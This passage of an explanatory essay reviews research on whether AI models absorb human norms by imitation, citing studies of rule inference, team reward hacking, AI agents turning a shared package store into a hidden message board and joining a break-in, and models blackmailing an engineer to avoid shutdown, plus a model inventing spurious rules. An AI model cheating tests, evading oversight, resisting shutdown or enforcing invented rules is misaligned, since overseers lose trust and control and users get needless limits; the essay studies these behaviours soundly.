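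Copying everything was also a sensible strategy for the newcomer, because adding a star takes almost no effort and a message that contains everything the others include will usually get an answer. But a newcomer that always uses the star and the lightning bolt together never discovers that the lightning bolt would have been enough. As with causal confusion, it would have to experiment to find out, by leaving out the star and seeing whether the others still answer.

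### Making the quirks expensive

To test whether newcomers would copy more selectively when copying left less room to answer, Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and introduced much longer quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. A selective newcomer would leave out long quirks such as the sonnet but still copy short ones such as the lightning bolt.

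Instead, nearly all the newcomers answered fewer questions correctly and followed the rule less often. Gemma 4 31B had followed rules best, but its scores on both measures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately and ran out of words.

Their evidence for this is indirect. Accuracy and rule-following fell most for the modules and models that had copied the most quirks earlier, which fits their explanation, but the models could also have handled the limit badly in some other way. The standard instructions listed for newcomers already ask for fewer than 200 words, so the limit itself may not have been new to them, which would make the long quirks a more likely cause. Counting how many newcomers wrote sonnets would provide much more direct evidence.

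Wynn and colleagues contrast these results with Keupp's experiment in which copying destroyed somebody else's property. But no child took the debate test, and the newcomers faced a very different loss, that of their own words and correct answers. The marshmallow experiment is a closer match, because the children who copied lost out themselves, and most of them left at least some of the marshmallows in the finished towers. The results therefore do not establish that children are selective in situations where language models are not.

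The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The newcomer usually ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the three models with detailed module results were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might not solve the problem, though, because the combinations that followed rules better also copied more quirks.

### Silly rules in a café

A month later, another team that included Hadfield tested stronger models. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the newcomer in a simulated building, such as a café or a post office, with several other agents. The newcomer has to reach one place, such as the counter, and then leave. One of 50 hidden rules applies to everyone. The rule might forbid a particular door, allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require a zigzag queue or assign seats by shirt color.

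The newcomer can break the rule, but any agent that does so gets a red X that everyone can see for one turn. The agent also loses 20 points, as much as it earns for completing the whole task. During 200 turns in the café, the newcomer keeps a written statement of what it thinks the rule is. One of the other agents does not know the rule either, so there are usually some penalties to observe.

The newcomer then takes its final statement into new test rounds, in which the most direct route breaks the rule. Li and colleagues count a round as a joint success only if the newcomer completes the task without breaking the rule. The table gives the share of joint successes in the café:

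| Newcomer | Where agents may go | How or when they may move | How they must queue | Who may use which space | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 48% | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 45% | 21% | 48% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 0% | 38% | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100% | 85% | 92% | 85% | 91% |

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 55.3 percent overall, and fell only to 51.3 percent in unfamiliar buildings. Four smaller open models never scored above 4 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it.

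Human volunteers reached 88 percent on a sample of 25 rules, but this figure uses the best performance for each rule. It is evidence that people can solve most of these problems, but it is not a basis for comparing an average person with Claude Opus 5.

The large penalty gives a newcomer a selfish reason to obey, so NormGym tests whether a model can find and follow a rule, but not whether it shows restraint.

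Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents by reinforcement learning, with a separate agent for each rule. Without penalties for collisions and rule-breaking, one type completed every task in the café. With the penalties, its task score fell to 11 percent and it achieved joint success in only 8 percent of rounds. It waited on more than half of its turns and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of rounds. The joint score also requires the agent to finish the task, because an agent that never moves would have no violations.

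### Learning from other agents' behavior

The stronger language models quickly got better at stating the rule during the first 50 turns, then stopped improving, although they kept breaking rules and receiving penalties. They improved most after breaking the rule themselves, less after seeing somebody else break it, and hardly at all after seeing others obey it.

In one round, GPT-5.6 Sol thought that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It then watched other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but changed its mind only after receiving a penalty itself. Although obedient behavior is often weak evidence of a rule, as the example of the clerk and the mail showed, 173 unpunished exceptions should be more than enough to reject one.

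The way Li and colleagues presented the evidence may explain some of this. According to their appendix, the prompt described the newcomer's own visible penalties in words but showed other agents' penalties as red crosses in an image. The newcomer's memory normally covered only the last ten turns, and a separate store held a few older turns that had involved penalties, so it would never have had all 173 moves in view at once. However, it did not need to remember them all, because it could revise its statement on every turn.

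Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own mistakes. A machine that mostly learns rules by breaking them would be much less useful where the first violation does harm. For example, an office assistant program should be able to learn not to read a colleague's mail without first doing so.

### Distractors and surplus rules

One of Li and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict the debate study. They took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100 percent and gave all the other agents an extra habit that was not part of the rule, such as always using the same exit or waiting after every move. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight. In the main text, they report that it never mistook the extra habit for the rule, and conclude that simple imitation does not explain its success.

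The results in the appendix are less favorable. The model did worse on both rules that banned a particular door. In one of these cases, it treated the other agents' pauses as evidence of queueing and giving way, and missed the ban. It did not infer that everyone must pause after each move, but the distracting habit still influenced the rule it inferred.

The test could also have missed harmless copying, because a newcomer that copied the pauses but still finished in time, without breaking the real rule, would have scored 100 percent. Wynn and colleagues counted copied quirks directly. Both results can therefore be right, since a model might copy pointless habits without failing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered the rules it was tested on, so the experiment does not show how a distractor would affect it while it was learning a harder rule.

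Other results suggest that strong models readily infer rules that do not exist. Li and colleagues divided the models' final statements into separate rules and found that 43 percent of Claude Opus 5's rules were spurious, meaning that neither the true norm nor the instructions supported them. Another 29 percent only repeated general advice from the instructions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, so the exact percentages depend on its judgment.

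Claude Opus 5 still had the best score, so its extra rules cannot usually have done much harm. For example, a customer who wrongly avoids one corner of a café can still order coffee. In adding rules, the model resembles the three-year-olds whom Schmidt and colleagues called "promiscuous normativists". But the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, so, unlike the children, it cannot object when somebody else breaks a rule.

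### Practice in obeying and in judging

Li and colleagues then tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used reinforcement learning on 33 of the rules and tested the model on the other 17. They trained one version to choose the true rule from a list, another to choose permitted actions, a third to judge whether somebody else's move broke the rule, and a fourth to both act and judge.

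| Practice | Task score | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Choosing the rule from a list | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Choosing permitted actions | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Acting and judging | 44.1% | 13.7% |

The combined training produced the best result, which suggests that judging other agents may help a model follow a rule itself. That would be a parallel with children, who both follow rules and correct others. But the numbers of successes are very small. With three test rounds for each of 17 rules, 13.7 percent is seven successes out of 51, and 2.0 percent is one.

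The comparison is also uneven, because the versions that practiced acting had a head start. The researchers had first fine-tuned them on successful rounds in which nobody broke the rule, a form of behavioral cloning. The version that practiced only judging started from the original model. It completed no more of its tasks than the untrained model did, so its score of zero may reflect an inability to get around the building.

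After training, the model's accuracy at judging whether somebody else was breaking a rule rose from 53 to 80 percent on new rules, where guessing would give 50 percent. This ability was not enough to make it obey a rule while carrying out a task. The trained models also still barely changed their statements of the rule after watching others, so the training did not solve the problem that had prompted it.

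### Cheating that spreads through a team

The newcomers in these studies did not know the rule, and most of their neighbors followed it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), by contrast, the agents knew the rule from their instructions, and many of them then saw a teammate break it.

The experiments were about reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, so a program could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed this test, or report the problem.

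Among agents running on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of those that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

When a label in the record showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34 percent) still cheated. Some of these agents might have cheated without an example, since 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round of an earlier team experiment, when the record was still empty.

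Vaid traced that first-round cheating to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, and only four of 68 team agents cheated when he removed it. The agents apparently read a statement about what the system would accept as permission to cheat, even though their instructions explicitly prohibited the trick.

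A teammate's cheat might also spread because it shows the others how to cheat. When Vaid gave single agents a working trick without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. An accepted cheat in the team record usually had a much larger effect. Measurements inside an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, also suggest that permission matters. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector applied to a network's internal activity, to identify when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only modest support.

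Cheating also spread without official approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

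Whether agents carry cheating over to new work seems to depend on what they can remember. In a different experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of the agents that had started with an empty record, 32 percent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent.

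Imitation weakened restraint here, as it did in the experiments in which younger children took stickers after watching others do so. Similarly, an office assistant program told not to read colleagues' mail might see in a shared log that another program had read some and that the system had marked that program's task as complete. If the assistant copied successful programs, it would learn to ignore the rule.

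Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, only 12 did, and after two warnings only two did. Like a parent's "no!", the warning identified a particular action as forbidden. It was much less effective once the system had labeled the cheat as accepted, with 82 percent of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

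Cheating spread among all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested and among two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it had evidently noticed the problem and was not just failing to copy a difficult trick. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but he tested only one Anthropic model. He also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Resistance to bad examples therefore seems to vary with the model and the setting, and the experiments do not show what kind of training produces it.

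## Arguments for and against carrying the lesson over to AI

Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) introduced many readers interested in AI to overimitation. According to SuperSummary's *The Alignment Problem Part 3 Summary & Analysis*, Christian contrasts children with chimpanzees in his chapter on imitation and suggests that children copy useless steps because they make a sophisticated judgment about what the demonstrator intends. He also describes advantages of imitation over trial and error and over direct instruction, but these concern how well a learner picks things up, not whether it treats them as binding. If children copy because they judge intentions, a machine that copies without doing so is a different kind of learner. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) also connects the puzzle boxes with machine imitation, but it focuses on whether a learner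 understands causes.

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued more broadly that people are neglected evidence about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Many people come to care about one another, and some about animals, so some process during their lives must produce those values. Turner and Pope want researchers to find out how that process works. Skeptics reply that human kindness may depend on conditions that would not hold for a very powerful AI, such as roughly equal power between individuals. The proposal is a good reason to study children, but it doesn't establish whether copying is the process that produces their values.

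### Safety from accurate imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend machine imitation without assuming that the machine learns any norms. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A program that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a very bad imitation. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not do both.

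The argument depends only on accurate prediction. If nobody in the data ever took an action, an accurate clone will not take it either, whether people think the action is wrong or have never thought of it. But an accurate clone would also copy ordinary wrongdoing, such as reading colleagues' mail.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments that an imitator might become dangerous anyway. One of these, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that very good prediction can require decisions about what to pay attention to. The part of the system that makes these decisions might pursue accurate prediction as a goal and conclude that it could predict better if it controlled all of humanity's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would first have to believe that its decisions could affect the outside world, but its past decisions would have affected only a computation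 that ends in a prediction. A model of the world in which they affect nothing else would fit that experience equally well and be much simpler, so the system would have little reason to consider a more complicated model.

The 2019 online post *Just Imitate Humans?* contains an early version of the argument. It proposed recording what a household of people typed in response to images, videos and sounds, then running many fast copies of a policy learned from the recordings. A critic worried that the policy might learn to plan before it learned what people want. The post's author answered that the learner would quickly reject powerful planning, because planning of that kind, for almost any goal, would predict behavior absent from the recordings, such as seizing power. The critic replied that this argument fits an ideal learner better than a neural network, which might learn to plan in general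 before it learned the limits of human planning. Nobody in the discussion had evidence on how long the dangerous period between the two might last.

Accuracy is also hardest to guarantee in situations the recordings do not cover, as the driving experiments showed. The argument no longer applies once reinforcement learning follows imitation.

### Imitators that learned to invent

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe language models as "efficient imitation engines", more like print or libraries than individual agents. They mention overimitation as an example of faithful copying, but stress that children also work out what people are trying to do and how things work.

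In one test, participants had to choose a substitute for the cardboard sleeve on a hot cup of coffee. A coffee lid goes with the sleeve but would not help, while a plant pot would. Across problems like this, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time, and 30 adults chose it 96 percent of the time. Five language models were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing a useful substitute. In other experiments, four-year-olds discovered which blocks made a machine light up by trying them out. Language models struggled to reach the right conclusions from descriptions of what the children had done.

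The paper's title refers to what these models cannot "(yet)" do, and newer models have surpassed the results. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation that summer, each in its own isolated environment. The agents discovered that they could all reach an internal store of software packages, and they turned it into a message board where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Using the store this way is much the same kind of invention as using a plant pot to hold a hot cup.

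About 700 of the agents later helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators also found refusals and restraint, and it remains unclear how the agents acquired either kind of behavior. But inventiveness makes the analogy both more important and harder to rely on. A program that only repeats what people do seldom needs a limit that nobody has demonstrated, whereas one that finds new methods will reach situations where no demonstrator has ever held back, so it has no restraint to copy.

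### Copying without wanting to

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people and language models imitate in fundamentally different ways. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that in pre-training, a network that observes the letter "a" in some context becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so the observation turns directly into behavior. People have no such mechanism. Someone who watches a skateboarder has to want to skateboard before she copies him, and she is more likely to want to if she admires him than if she despises him.

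Byrnes also imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but would not feel she ought to queue. Most people want to fit in, so what Ahmed does affects what seems right to them as well as what seems useful.

This difference initially favors language models, because they copy without needing a motive and so can pick up decent behavior from human text quite directly. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason current models generally seem nice. He worries that reinforcement learning may become a larger part of training, and he expects the most powerful future systems to learn by reinforcement alone. The analogy would not apply to such a system, because it would not learn by imitation.

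### What the learner wants

In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes calls the missing motive "Approval Reward". It makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to is pleased with them. In his account, people come to respond to imagined approval too, which is why they take pride in following norms when alone and punish those who break them. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes innate signals that direct people's attention to their peers' faces, voices and behavior. Byrnes's proposed brain circuit is still hypothetical, but his account would explain why children care about the rules of a pointless game.

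Developers could try to supply approval themselves. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. Training a model on people's judgments of its answers works in a similar way. But the paper counts any regularity in behavior as a norm, so an office habit of drinking coffee at ten would qualify. Byrnes also doubts that supplying approval would produce the right motive. He thinks a robot rewarded whenever someone noticed it following a rule would learn to want to be noticed following rules.

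A better reply is that a language model may not need to want approval, because it has learned to predict people who do. Their pride, guilt and fear of embarrassment affect what they write. Byrnes accepts that language models show some of the behavior he attributes to Approval Reward, and takes no position on whether that behavior will last as the models become more capable. If it does, it may not matter much in practice whether the model wants approval.

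### Whether the rules cover the learner

Three-year-olds objected to mistakes in a game only when the person making them belonged to their own group. A machine could likewise learn a human norm accurately but infer that it applies only to humans. Human text provides some evidence for that inference, since many science-fiction stories are about AIs that break human rules.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found signs of such a problem in Anthropic's models. They tested models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where blackmailing an engineer would prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers suggest that when a scenario differs too much from a model's safety training, the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories.

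They therefore trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. So training can help a model treat rules as applying to AI, although 19 percent is still far too high.

Gillian Hadfield argues in a talk, *Alignment is social*, that developers should align AI with social processes and institutions, not individuals. Stories written in advance could not achieve this alone, because institutions keep changing their rules.

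### Whether it corrects others

Children applied the rules of daxing to a puppet as well as to themselves. A wish for approval does not fully explain this, because scolding a rule-breaker earns approval only if people already see such scolding as a sign of good values. A language model's training data does at least include many examples of people correcting one another.

Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that judging other people's choices can improve a model's own conduct. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, which reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

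The researchers then used conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself faced temptation. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment. Giving advice resembles the children's enforcement in that the learner applies a standard to somebody else, although the user asked for the advice and the children corrected the puppet unprompted. NormGym also gave weak evidence that practice in judging others helps.

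The small effect of examples alone counts against the simplest version of the analogy. The model was trained on thousands of examples of restraint in almost the same situation, yet it learned far more when the examples included reasons.

Developers might not want a machine to correct people as freely as children do. In NormGym, Claude Opus 5 inferred many rules that did not exist, and a program that enforced such rules in an office would be a nuisance or worse.

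### Whether training for results wears the constraint away

Reinforcement learning might change a model too little to erase what it learned from people. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes researchers' argument that training for checkable results helps a model find reasoning patterns it already has but adds no fundamentally new ones. Byrnes illustrates a similar point with made-up numbers. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of answering a hard mathematical problem correctly. Pre-training might raise this to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent and training for correct results to 30 percent. Pre-training would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten by which the chance increased.

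This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the step from 0.1 to 30 percent turns something the model almost never does into something it does often. Suppose an office assistant program has copied clerks who open a colleague's mail 1 percent of the time. Opening the mail always reveals a free hour, while asking around works half the time. If engineers repeatedly keep the successful attempts and train the program to copy them, every round doubles the odds that it will open the mail. After k rounds, those odds are

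2^k × 0.01 / 0.99

The program opens the mail 56 percent of the time after seven rounds and 91 percent after ten, without having had to learn a new behavior. The copied restraint would be safe only if the starting probability of opening the mail were exactly zero, and neural networks almost never assign zero probability to anything.

Brennan and colleagues calculate how long a learned restraint would last in a simple model. A learner repeatedly meets a situation in which people reward good conduct and never reward finishing the task. It then enters training that rewards only finishing the task. If it starts with no preference and remembers everything, the share of its copies that break the rule is

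(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

Here h is the number of earlier lessons in good conduct and n is the number of task-only lessons. The table shows how many task-only lessons it takes before half of the copies break the rule, and how many it takes before an evaluator who checks one copy each time has probably seen a violation.

| Earlier lessons in good conduct | Half of the copies break the rule | First violation likely |
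|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Unlimited, with fading memory | 7 | 5 |

More lessons in good conduct delay the first violation much less than they delay the general change in behavior. If the evaluator checks 100 copies instead of one, a violation becomes likely by the fourth task-only lesson, even after 1,000 lessons in good conduct. In the last row, each new lesson moves the learner's tendency a tenth of the way toward whatever people have just rewarded, so a long history of good conduct gives almost no protection.

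The team found the same pattern in small neural networks that predicted which action people would reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after about 21 task-only lessons in each situation. Networks trained only on their newest experience broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four such lessons.

Language models also benefit from reminders. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The models' scores on tests of their values fell, although models trained on those values from the beginning still scored higher than the others. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, succeeded 20 to 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. Mixing 3,000 old safety examples into the chemistry material brought the rate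 back to about 2 percent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that behavior learned in pre-training is far more robust than behavior learned in fine-tuning. This would make norms absorbed from ordinary human text more robust than norms taught in fine-tuning.

Other experiments are more discouraging. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models fine-tuned on the same examples can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand. The documents had an effect like the adult's introduction to the clock-hand game. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how durable such an effect is. A model was trained on documents about a charter of rules for assigning trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit favored the same ship. When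 the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13 percent.

Before the change, the model followed the charter about as often when doing so cost more. Afterward, it did so less often as the cost rose. The charter had worked somewhat like a side constraint, but became one consideration to weigh against profit. In conversation, however, the model endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the problem.

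Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using another model and tasks in which the charter and profit still favored the same choice. Earlier training on the charter had increased charter-following by 34 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but the increase was only 8 percent with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper ship, even though it had never been rewarded for breaking the charter. But these models had learned an invented charter from synthetic documents, and norms found throughout centuries of human writing may be harder to override.

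Reinforcement learning does not always weaken constraints. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training for checkable results improved reasoning without weakening safety guardrails. Kutasov's team found that models that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout reinforcement learning, although that training was aimed at harmless behavior.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly, devoting 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than one given only the standard training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. When the researchers then trained both models to give bad medical advice, the first model's behavior on other tests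 deteriorated less.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether breaking a rule helps the model earn its reward. Being rude doesn't help a model solve an equation, but an office assistant program can save time by reading private mail. Jagadeesh's results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a constraint it rewards, but they don't show that a copied constraint survives without further support. Children rarely have to maintain a norm without such support, because adults keep correcting them for years.

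Developers could also build in a prohibition instead of relying on a learned one. In Brennan's model, task-only training cannot weaken a built-in prohibition, but experience cannot correct it either. If people want the forbidden action one time in twenty, a system that never takes it fails after an average of 20 encounters. A program banned from reading colleagues' mail would therefore need some way to recognize when a colleague has asked it to read theirs.
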